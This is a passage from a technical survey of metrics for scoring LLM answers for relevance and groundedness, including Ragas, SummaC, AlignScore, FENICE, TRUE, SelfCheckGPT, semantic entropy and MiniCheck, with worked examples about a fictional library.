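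Those figures are less impressive than they look. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and a Kendall correlation of 0.879 means that SemScore ordered 62 of them the same way people did. BERTScore agreed with people on 61 pairs and ROUGE-L on 59. Two of the models had no instruction training and got very low grades. Such outliers inflate Pearson correlations, as Mathur and colleagues showed for translation. The study also contains no correlation for single responses.

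Agreement can be much weaker on specialised texts. *SEFORA* (2026) compares pieces of feedback on student essays. Two small embedding models, MiniLM and MPNet, had correlations below 0.3 with human similarity scores. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only when each piece began with a phrase describing it as an instructor's feedback. Even this result was too weak for reliable evaluation, according to the study.

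### Ragas: turning the answer back into a question

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, found a way to compare like with like without a reference answer. If an answer addresses a question well, they reasoned, a reader who sees only the answer should be able to guess the question. Their method has three steps:

1. An LLM receives the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. The original prompt was simply "Generate a question for the given answer."
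2. An embedding model converts the real question q and each generated question qᵢ into vectors.
3. The score is the mean cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(E(q), E(qᵢ))

E stands for the embedding. Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the questions and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to embed them.

For the library question, the calculation might look like this, with invented questions and similarities:

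| Answer | Generated questions | Cosines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harwick library opens 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join free, others pay £20 a year." | "When is Harwick library open and how much does it cost to join?" "What are Harwick library's hours and membership fees?" "When can I visit Harwick library, and what do members pay?" | 0.98, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.95 |
| "Harwick library opens 9 to 5 on weekdays." | "When is Harwick library open on weekdays?" "What are Harwick library's weekday hours?" "What time does Harwick library open during the week?" | 0.86, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.83 |
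| "The library building dates from 1911." | "When was the library built?" "How old is the library building?" "What year does the library date from?" | 0.66, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.63 |

The method ranks these answers sensibly. It also penalises the incomplete answer, as Es and colleagues intended. They define a relevant answer as one that addresses the question directly, without gaps or redundant material, so their "answer relevance" partly measures completeness. It does not measure truth or groundedness. If the first answer gave the wrong opening hours, the LLM would probably generate the same questions and the score would not change. An invented student discount would lower the score only if it changed the generated questions.

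The LLM that writes the questions sees only the answer. If someone asks about the library, "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays" is a natural reply, but the LLM can't know what "it" is. Its questions will be vaguer, and the score will probably drop even though the reply is relevant. The problem is worse with a bare "Yes." An LLM could also easily recover the original question from a reply that merely restates it, so the method shares that weakness with the direct cosine.

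The score is now common enough to be listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The formula is unchanged in the library's documentation from before version 0.4, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*. The library generates three questions by default and takes only the real question and the answer as inputs. An older version of Ragas' *Response Relevancy* also listed the retrieved passages as an input, although the formula doesn't use them. In the newer documentation's example, a short sentence giving the date in answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917, so even a direct and complete answer can score below 1.

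NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas score, describes an extra rule for noncommittal answers such as "I don't know". If all the generated questions are flagged as noncommittal, the score is 0. This rule catches some empty replies, but it also penalises honest ones. When the source lacks the information, "I don't know" is the right answer, yet it scores lower than an irrelevant fact about 1911.

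### What WikiEval tests

Es and colleagues validated their scores on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote one question about each page's introduction, then answered it with the introduction in its prompt. To get a less relevant answer for comparison, the researchers gave ChatGPT the question alone and told it to answer "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair. They agreed about 90% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

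Annotators preferred the answer with the higher Ragas score in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT matched the annotators in 52% of pairs when it graded each answer from 0 to 10, with ties broken at random, and in 40% when it picked the better answer directly. With one pair per page, 78% is 39 of 50, and the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 87%. The advantage over ChatGPT's grades is probably real, but ChatGPT was a 2023 model given a simple prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current LLM judges.

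The larger problem is that the weaker answers are incomplete but usually on topic, so WikiEval mostly tests whether the score can detect missing content. It doesn't include answers made to be accurate but irrelevant, like the sentence about 1911, or replies that restate the question. Each pair also contains two answers to the same question, which is a fair way to test a ranking but can't establish whether 0.8 on one question means the same as 0.8 on another, or which score should count as a pass.

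### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

The cosine between two unrelated texts can be far above 0 because some models place all their vectors in a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. If every vector from the model also has a third entry of 10, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. The cosine of the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would rise from −1 to about 0.98, so the two pairs' cosines would differ by only about 0.01 instead of 1.

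Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions, in 19 models. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. In the nine most crowded models, cosine had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the labels of seven datasets. Removing the ten dominant directions from the vectors raised the correlation to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. Comparing the rank order of the vectors' entries instead of their values also helped.

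Most of the models with crowded vectors were plain language models not trained for similarity. E5-Mistral was an exception, since its vectors were crowded even though it was trained with cosine. No simple alternative beat cosine by a useful margin on the ten models with well-spread vectors, which included most of the dedicated embedding models. Crowding is therefore a reason to check an embedding model before using it rather than to give up cosine.

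Unrelated texts may not score near 0, even when the vectors are well spread. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) used a multilingual sentence embedding model to compare explanations of whether a drug had caused a side effect. Explanations that addressed unrelated questions had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.40. Ragas has no equivalent of the baseline used to rescale BERTScore, but a developer could make one by scoring answers against randomly chosen questions.

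Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make a more radical criticism in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied linear recommender models, which represent users and items as vectors and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine between the films to 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions fit the data equally well, so the cosine is arbitrary.

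Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective does not give unique cosines. A second objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, does, though they are not necessarily good ones. For deep models, including those that embed text, they expected similar problems but did not prove them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that an invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines.

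Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training causes the problem. If every vector must have length 1 during training, the model can't stretch some entries freely, so the arbitrariness disappears. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, but says that sentence embedding models normalise during training.

That is true of models trained contrastively on cosine, but not of every sentence embedding model. The original Sentence-BERT was trained with a classifier that took vectors of any length and whose weights could have cancelled out a rescaling of their entries. The model's cosines still matched human ratings fairly well, so cosines can be useful in practice even when training could have left them arbitrary. Bouhsine's argument shows that training can fix the cosine between two questions, but not that this cosine measures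 the relevance of an answer.

### The telecom study

A study at Ericsson illustrates how much the choice of model matters. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, ran RAG systems on 715 questions about telecom standards. Each system retrieved one passage per question, and the researchers recorded whether it was the right one. The mean Ragas relevance score ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. Five of the seven set-ups were:

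| Embedding model | LLM | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Embedder | Mistral | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted to telecom | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BGE-large | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| BGE-large, adapted to telecom | Mistral | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| BGE-large, adapted to telecom | Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Adapting LLM-Embedder to telecom texts raised the number of correct passages retrieved from 493 to 515 but lowered the mean relevance score from 0.90 to 0.70, so a developer who chose between the models by mean score would have rejected the better retriever. The adapted model had probably learned to separate telecom sentences that the general model placed close together, since the answers can't have become that much less relevant.

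The score also barely distinguished answers based on the right passage from answers based on the wrong one. In the first set-up, the gap between the mean relevance scores was 0.02, while the factual correctness score, which compares the answer's statements with a reference, fell from 0.77 to 0.22. The relevance gap is a little more informative than it looks, because the relevance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.04. If they were roughly normally distributed, a random answer from the right passage would outscore one from the wrong passage about 64% of the time. In the last set-up, the mean relevance scores were equal.

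This is only partly a failure. A pure relevance score should accept an answer that addresses the question, even if the answer comes from the wrong passage and is false. But some of the system's replies were not answers at all. One began "NO ANSWER FOUND" and then repeated what the question had asked about. An LLM can easily reconstruct the question from text like that.

Roychowdhury and colleagues found that some of the generated questions were wrong or mere paraphrases, but they objected mainly to treating cosine similarity as an absolute score. They considered the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference unreliable for the same reason.

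### Newer comparisons with human ratings

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared their own version of the Ragas scores with two annotators' ratings. They asked 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators rated each answer's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. To make the Ragas scores comparable, the researchers converted scores below 0.25 to 0, scores above 0.75 to 1 and the rest to 0.5. The converted scores matched the human ratings exactly for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the document.

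The data don't justify much confidence in the score, although Rehman and colleagues call its agreement with the annotators strong. The annotators rated every answer about the textbook and the policy brief as fully relevant, so a program that always output 1 would have matched them perfectly. For *Alice*, the annotators marked a few answers down, but the low scores mostly went to different ones. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.066 there, no better than guessing. All the questions were answerable from the documents, and a harder test would need a good number of irrelevant answers.

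A metric can also correlate with human ratings across different questions without distinguishing better systems from worse ones. Brabant (2026) explains this problem in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, after testing metrics from four libraries on one company's RAG system. People tend to rate answers to easy questions higher, so a metric that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with their ratings, even though it would give every system the same score. The Ragas relevance score may have a similar problem, because some questions are easier than others to reconstruct from any reasonable answer. Brabant recommends testing metrics on at least two systems that answer the same questions. WikiEval's paired design avoids this problem, despite its limits.

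### Models that read the question and the answer together

A cross-encoder trained for search is a natural alternative because its training task is close to judging relevance. It reads a query and a passage together and learns to score passages that answer the query above those that don't. It should rank a restated question lower than cosine similarity does, provided its training data included passages that repeat a query without answering it. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) includes several such models, trained on the MS MARCO search dataset, alongside others trained on similarity ratings. But it tests them on questionnaire items, so its results don't show how well they judge LLM answers. Before using one, a developer would have to check its scores against human ratings on a sample with plenty of off-topic and evasive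 answers.

Entailment models can use the question too. Risch and colleagues describe a method that merges a question and its answer into one statement, so that "When does the library open on Saturdays?" and "At 10" become "The library opens at 10 on Saturdays." An NLI model can then test whether the source entails the statement. The question supplies context that "At 10" lacks, but the score measures groundedness, not relevance.

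## Scoring groundedness with entailment probabilities

To score groundedness with an NLI model, an evaluator uses the source as the premise, the answer as the hypothesis and the entailment probability as the score. This method needs no reference answer, and it takes little computation because many NLI models have only a few hundred million parameters.

The main difficulty is that NLI models are trained on pairs of short texts, while sources and answers can run to many paragraphs. Most refinements therefore split the texts into pieces, score the pieces and combine the scores.

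### Training on pairs of short texts

To make an NLI model, developers usually take a general language model such as RoBERTa or T5 and train it further on pairs of texts with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. For a new pair, the model computes a raw score for each label (e, n and c) and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c))

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that these probabilities aren't calibrated. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the source supports 90% of claims with that score.

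They trained their own model, SENTLI, on five datasets. One was FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The other four are common choices for training NLI models:

| Dataset | Texts | Training pairs | Average premise (tokens) | Average hypothesis (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Image captions | 550,152 | 17 | 10 |
| MultiNLI | Many genres of writing and speech | 392,702 | 28 | 13 |
| ANLI | Short passages, with hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model | 162,865 | 80 | 13 |
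| VitaminC | Mostly Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit | 370,653 | 43 | 18 |

VitaminC is especially useful for checking facts. Its annotators wrote claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes. The two versions may differ by a single number, so a model has to use that number to get both labels right. Such pairs also discourage a known shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone.

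Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, measured how much an NLI model's training data affect its ability to check summaries. They combined six datasets of news summaries that people had labeled for consistency with the source article, and averaged each checker's balanced accuracy over the six. The simpler of their two methods, using large NLI models, scored 66.6% when the model was trained on SNLI (whose premises are image captions), 70.9% with MultiNLI, and 72.1% with MultiNLI and VitaminC together.

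None of the four datasets has long texts. Schuster and colleagues count an average of 679 tokens per article and 63 per summary in Laban and colleagues' benchmark. Many NLI models accept only 512 tokens, so the end of a long article is cut off. Even short articles can cause errors. In one example from Laban and colleagues, a four-sentence article supported only two of a summary's three sentences, yet an NLI model given both full texts assigned the summary an entailment probability of 0.91.

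Long answers may be a bigger problem than long sources. Schuster and colleagues found that SENTLI did worse as the hypothesis got longer, probably because a longer text contains several claims that may need different labels. When the hypothesis was short, the model handled premises much longer than those it was trained on, until they approached its input limit.

### Unsupported but not contradicted

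A neutral verdict counts as a failure of groundedness, since unsupported additions are perhaps the most typical hallucinations. For the unsupported claim "Students pay half price", an NLI model might output 0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.06 for contradiction, so only the low entailment probability would reveal the problem.

The neutral class also includes sentences that make no factual claim. BEGIN, one of the datasets in *TRUE*, divides neutral chatbot replies into hallucinated, off-topic and generic ones, and *TRUE* counts all three as inconsistent. In a manual review of 62 dialogue responses, *TRUE* found 10 in which metrics wrongly marked personal statements, such as "I've never heard of stamps", as ungrounded. Metrics could make the same mistake with an LLM's "I hope this helps!", so it makes sense to remove such sentences before scoring.

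### SummaC: every sentence against every sentence

Laban and colleagues reasoned that an NLI model should receive the kind of input it was trained on. Their method, SummaC, splits the source and the answer into sentences and runs the model on every pair. For each answer sentence, it keeps the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gives it. The simpler version then takes the mean. With s₁, s₂, … for the source sentences and a₁, …, a_N for the answer sentences, the formula is:

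score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(sᵢ entails aⱼ)

In the example that had scored 0.91, the best values for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence is at fault.

The formula has the same structure as BERTScore's precision, with sentences in place of tokens and entailment in place of cosine similarity.

Keeping only the maximum lets one mistaken high score make an unsupported sentence look grounded. A second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all of an answer sentence's scores. It sorts them into 50 bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method, but it makes a low score harder to trace to particular sentences.

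Comparing every article sentence with every summary sentence also takes time. A 33-sentence article and a three-sentence summary require 99 runs of the NLI model. On one graphics card, SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, while an NLI model that read each article and summary in one pass processed 6,200.

### SENTLI: re-reading the best evidence

A source sentence can mean something different when read with its neighbours, so SENTLI, the method from Schuster and colleagues, adds a second pass to restore some of this context. It first scores every source sentence against the claim. It then joins the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores into a new premise and runs the model again. It does this once with the supporting sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, then averages the results.

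Suppose a source contains the sentence "The council made membership free in May" and, a page later, "It reversed the decision in June." The first sentence alone seems to entail "Membership is free." The model may detect the reversal if its second pass includes both sentences.

With K = 5, the second reading raised the mean of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528 on ContractNLI, a dataset of claims about contracts that average 80 sentences. It made almost no difference to the overall result on Laban and colleagues' news summaries.

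Schuster and colleagues also tested whether embedding similarity could find the evidence instead. When each method was set to find 80% of the relevant contract passages, 41% of the passages that SENTLI selected were relevant, compared with 31% for SentenceT5, a sentence embedding model, and 8% for ordinary BERT embeddings. Embedding similarity does worse because a sentence like "We discuss later whether membership is free" is very similar to "Membership is free" but isn't evidence for it.

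### AlignScore: larger chunks and broader training

AlignScore compares each answer sentence with chunks of the source instead of single source sentences. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each answer sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. A chunk of this size usually contains several paragraphs, so most pronouns stay with what they refer to and most qualifications stay with the claims they qualify.

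AlignScore's training data is also broader, with 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, paraphrase detection and question answering. These tasks can be combined because they all involve a relation that AlignScore's developers call alignment. A follow-up paper, *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang et al., 2023), defines one text as aligned with another if the second supports all the information in the first. "I have been in the US" is aligned with "I have been in Kentucky", but "Kentucky has the best fried chicken" isn't, although "I have been in Kentucky" doesn't contradict it. A question-answering dataset can supply examples because a passage supports the right answer to a question but not a wrong one.

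More training data did not make AlignScore robust. Wang and colleagues found that it gave 0.98 to a correct sentence with the height "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence with "2000 ft". They removed noisy examples, added some with altered names and numbers, and trained a new model on about a tenth as much data. The new model's average ROC AUC over four benchmarks was 0.831, against 0.796 for AlignScore. On the benchmark made of LLM responses, AlignScore reached only 0.685. Later grounding checkers such as MiniCheck went further in using purpose-made training data.

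### FENICE and Ragas: claims instead of sentences

One sentence can contain several claims. If the source supports only one of the claims in "The library opens at 9 on weekdays and offers free parking", you can't tell which one from a single entailment probability. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) uses an LLM, or a smaller model trained to imitate it, to rewrite a summary as a list of short claims. It compares each claim with every source sentence, keeps its best score and averages these scores over the claims.

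The score for a pair is the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability. It runs from −1 to 1, and a neutral pair scores about 0. Scirè and colleagues subtract the contradiction probability to penalise claims that conflict with anything in the source. In a long source, however, taking the maximum mostly removes this penalty. If one sentence contradicts a claim (−0.9) and the others are neutral (about 0), the maximum is about 0, the same as for a claim that the source never mentions.

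Subtracting the contradiction probability can even make the results worse. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) ran SummaC both ways on its own benchmark in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*. Balanced accuracy was 75.1% with the entailment probability alone and 69.0% with the difference. When the premise was the whole article, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. Perhaps single sentences often look contradictory to an NLI model without their context.

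Ragas also has a *faithfulness* score. It keeps the structure of these methods but replaces the NLI model with an LLM:

1. An LLM receives the question and the answer and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more statements.
2. The LLM receives the source and the statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes/no verdict on whether the source supports each one.
3. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

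The library answer with the invented student discount might be split into five statements, on weekday hours, Saturday hours, residents, other members and students. The source supports four of them, so the score is 0.8. An LLM can combine evidence from different parts of a long source, but a yes/no verdict gives less information than a probability. An answer with three statements, for example, can get only four possible scores.

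Es and colleagues tested this score on WikiEval too. It agreed with the annotators' choice in 95% of pairs, while ChatGPT's grades from 0 to 10 did so in 72%. The test was fairly easy because ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair with the Wikipedia page in its prompt and the other without it. The pages covered events after the reported end of its training data, so the answer written without the page was likely to contain many unsupported statements. High agreement on this test doesn't show that the method can find one invented detail in an otherwise faithful answer.

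### The mean and the minimum can disagree

All these methods end by combining several scores into one, and the usual choice is the mean. Suppose that the library's source has two chunks. Chunk A gives the opening hours, and chunk B gives the fees and the age of the building. The entailment probabilities for a three-sentence answer are invented:

| Answer sentence | Chunk A | Chunk B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
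| "Harwick library opens at 9 on weekdays." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| "Residents join for free." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Students pay half price." | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mean of the best scores is (0.97 + 0.98 + 0.08) / 3 ≈ 0.68, and the minimum is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes if we use the mean but fails if we use the minimum.

The mean roughly estimates how much of an answer has support, which is useful for comparing systems. The minimum checks whether every sentence has support, which is closer to the strict definition of groundedness and to what a developer needs to stop a bad answer.

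Raising the threshold for the mean solves the problem only for short answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the answer in the table fails. But if nine sentences score 0.97 and the tenth, about the student discount, scores 0.08, the mean is 0.88 and the answer passes. The longer an answer is, the more invented claims it can contain and still pass.

The minimum has the opposite bias. If an NLI model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, a fully supported three-sentence answer passes 86% of the time, but a 20-sentence one passes only 36%.

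Experiments haven't shown whether the mean or the minimum is the better rule. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the mean gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. Schuster and colleagues, using SENTLI with its second reading on the same benchmark, got 73.3% with the mean and 73.5% with the minimum. News summaries are a weak test because most have three sentences or fewer, and the two rules are identical for a single sentence. Laban and colleagues even got 69.1% by using only the best-supported sentence of each summary, which ignores every error in the other sentences.

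### What splitting loses

Splitting a text into pieces can separate a claim from the words that give it meaning. "It closes at 1 on Saturdays" is clear in an answer about Harwick library, but as an isolated hypothesis it doesn't identify what closes, and a source sentence about a nearby café might seem to support it. When Ragas prompts an LLM to break an answer into statements, it includes the question, so the LLM can replace "it" with the library's name.

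The same problem affects the source. Scirè and colleagues describe a summary claim that the rugby player Billy Vunipola was about to return from injury. The best source sentence called him "the 24-years-old player", so the NLI model gave the pair a score of only 0.6. FENICE therefore runs a *coreference* model, which finds the different expressions that refer to the same person or thing. FENICE then scores versions of the source sentence with the other expressions filled in and keeps the highest score. A mistake by the coreference model could attach a fact to the wrong person and create false support.

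Some claims need evidence from several places. If one passage gives the weekday hours and another mentions Saturday opening, "The library opens six days a week" may follow only from the two together. SummaC and AlignScore would mark it as unsupported if the passages fell into different pieces. When a claim scores below 0.8, FENICE scores it again against blocks of five consecutive sentences and against the whole document. Schuster and colleagues found that scattered evidence was seldom a problem in their data because most sentences made sense on their own. It is probably a more common problem in RAG, where an LLM often combines passages from different documents.

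Extracting claims can also lose content. Scirè and colleagues compared claims extracted by GPT-3.5 with claims written by people, measuring the word overlap between each claim and its closest counterpart in the other set. The overlap averaged 80% for the extracted claims and 71% for the human ones. Some of the mismatch reflects different wording, but the lower figure for the human claims suggests that the LLM left some of them out. A false claim that the LLM leaves out can't lower the answer's score.

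Given these losses, smaller pieces may not be better. Laban and colleagues recommended splitting both texts into sentences, but in their results the benefit depended on the NLI model. Splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% with a model trained on MultiNLI alone, but a model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

Glover and colleagues compared more combinations with the latter model:

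| Premise | Hypothesis | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article (up to 500 tokens) | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| Single sentence | Single sentence | 75.1% |
| Best few sentences, joined | Single sentence | 76.1% |
| Whole article (up to 500 tokens) | Single sentence | 76.4% |
| Single sentence | Part of a sentence | 71.4% |

Splitting the answer into sentences helped, but splitting it further didn't. The source was best kept whole, as far as the model's input limit allowed. This may not apply to every NLI model, since Glover and colleagues found that some do much worse with long premises. They also found that the published thresholds for the simpler version of SummaC had been tuned on the test data, so small differences between papers' reported figures mean little.

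### The TRUE comparison

*TRUE* is still a useful comparison of the two families of score, though it dates from 2022 and its datasets contain no answers from current LLMs. It covers 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, and compares each text with its source using 12 metrics.

Some of the metrics took a third, question-based approach. They generate questions from the text under test, such as "How much do students pay?", and have a question-answering model answer them from the source. If the answer differs from the one in the text, or the source contains no answer, the text is probably ungrounded. Q², the best metric of this kind in *TRUE*, uses an NLI model to compare the two answers.

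The averages below leave out FEVER and VitaminC, because the NLI model inside SummaC had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER:

| Metric | Average ROC AUC on nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Large NLI model (T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI) | 0.815 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.814 |
| Q² (question-based) | 0.807 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.714 |
| QuestEval (question-based) | 0.714 |
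| Word overlap (F1) | 0.638 |
| Average of the large NLI model, SummaC and Q² | 0.860 |

The large NLI model scored a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one about 80% of the time, compared with about 71% for BERTScore. Size helped the NLI model, since a smaller T5 reached a ROC AUC of only 0.768. SummaC used a much smaller model and did almost as well as the large one.

BERTScore's results varied greatly between datasets. On BEGIN, it scored 0.879, higher than every other metric. The ungrounded replies there shared far fewer words with the source than the grounded ones, so even plain word overlap scored 0.864. On one set of very short news summaries, BERTScore scored 0.495, no better than guessing, while the large NLI model scored 0.838.

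Averaging the three best metrics raised the AUC to 0.860, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The results for pairs support this. Combining the two NLI methods gave 0.838, while combining either one with Q² gave 0.847 or 0.849. In most cases where the three-metric average corrected an error, only one of the metrics had been wrong.

All three metrics did worse on sources longer than about 200 words, even SummaC, which was designed to handle long sources. They also missed subtle errors, such as a text that called "philately" a French word when the source described it as the English version of a French word. However, some apparent failures seemed to come from mistakes in the human labels. Of 80 examples that all three metrics got wrong, 35 seemed to be mislabeled, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

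### Comparing an answer with other samples

Entailment can also help when there is no source. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had an LLM answer the same prompt 20 more times, on the theory that invented details change from one attempt to the next. In the NLI version of their method, each new answer is a premise and each sentence of the original answer is a hypothesis. A sentence's score is its average probability of contradiction across the new answers, calculated from the contradiction and entailment scores alone. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, uses the worst sentence's score for the whole answer.

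To compute *semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to a question and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the probability. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same and rises as their meanings diverge. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms the groups by distance between embeddings instead, which avoids running an NLI model on every pair. Both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy measure consistency, not support by a source. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, semantic entropy doesn't help when an LLM is consistently wrong. If all ten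 answers mention the same student discount, the entropy is 0 even though the library's source doesn't mention it.

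## Grounding checkers trained on claims from language models

Developers can train a model specifically to check claims against a source, instead of splitting texts to suit a general NLI model. Such *grounding checkers* learn from claims that contain several facts and from sources where the evidence for a fact is spread over several sentences. Most give only two verdicts, supported and unsupported.

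*MiniCheck* (2024), which set the pattern for later checkers, gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that airlines will blame the weather and labour problems. Another accepts the weather as an excuse but not the labour problems. An LLM summarised this as airlines arguing that both are beyond their control, and experts disagreeing. The summary contains four facts, and one of them, that experts disagree about the weather, is unsupported because nobody disputed that excuse. To find the error, a checker has to treat that fact separately and combine what the two speakers said.

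Training on NLI data alone prepares a model poorly for checking claims from language models. On ten datasets, most of them made up of LLM output, a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on the NLI dataset ANLI averaged 61.4% balanced accuracy. SummaC's simpler version averaged 67.9% and AlignScore 70.4%. The same Flan-T5 model trained on MiniCheck's data reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

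### How MiniCheck's training data is made

Real, labelled errors are scarce, and researchers need most of them for testing. MiniCheck's developers therefore used GPT-4 to make artificial examples in two ways. Their *claim-to-document* method starts with a claim written by a person and builds documents around it. With an invented claim about the library, it works like this:

1. An LLM splits the claim into facts. "Harwick library opens on Saturdays and is free for residents" contains two.
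2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For Saturday opening, they might be "The library opens on the same days as the museum" and "The museum closes only on Sundays."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing, such as the one about the museum closing on Sundays. The claim should now be unsupported. GPT-4 checks whether the fact still follows from the remaining sentence and the other facts, and the developers discard the document if it does.
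5. The developers recombine the facts into smaller claims and pair them with the documents. The document with the missing sentence still supports "Harwick library is free for residents."

The same claim thus appears with documents that support it and with very similar documents that don't. A model can't learn the right labels from the topic or the general wording, so it has to check whether the document contains the fact that supports the claim.

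The *document-to-claim* method starts with real documents, which are more natural than ones GPT-4 writes. It splits each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence. It then deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support. It also compares each summary sentence with the other two chunks, which may support part of it in different words.

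Each method produced about 7,000 examples, to which the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. Without the artificial examples, average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%, but with either kind alone it stayed above 71%. A model trained on data from a simpler method, in which GPT-4 wrote summaries and inserted errors directly, did worse than guessing on held-out claim-to-document examples.

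The automatic labels are noisy. Three of the developers checked 80 examples, and the labels matched their agreed verdicts about 79% of the time. Each developer's own verdicts matched the agreed ones 85% to 88% of the time.

MiniCheck also casts doubt on splitting answers into single facts before checking them, as FENICE and Ragas do. Splitting raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% and lowered the Flan-T5 model's from 74.7% to 73.3%, while multiplying the cost by two to four. A checker that has learned to handle several facts at once may not need this step.

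The best-known version of MiniCheck is the larger Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke Labs trained it on data generated by Llama-3.1-405B, and it ranked first in 2024 with a score of 77.4%.

### FactCG: longer chains of facts

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that MiniCheck's artificial claims were still too simple. They had GPT-4o turn documents into graphs, in which each link represents a relation between two things, and counted how many connected links each claim used. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71% of claims used only one link. In RAGTruth, a dataset of real LLM output, 43% to 51% did, depending on the task.

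To make harder examples, Lei and colleagues picked chains of three or four links from a document's graph and had GPT-4o write a claim that mentioned everything in the chain. For an unsupported example, GPT-4o removed one of the links from the document. The way each example is built determines its label, so no LLM has to judge whether the document supports the claim, though GPT-4o could still make mistakes when removing the link. They also converted about 14,600 examples from multi-step question-answering datasets.

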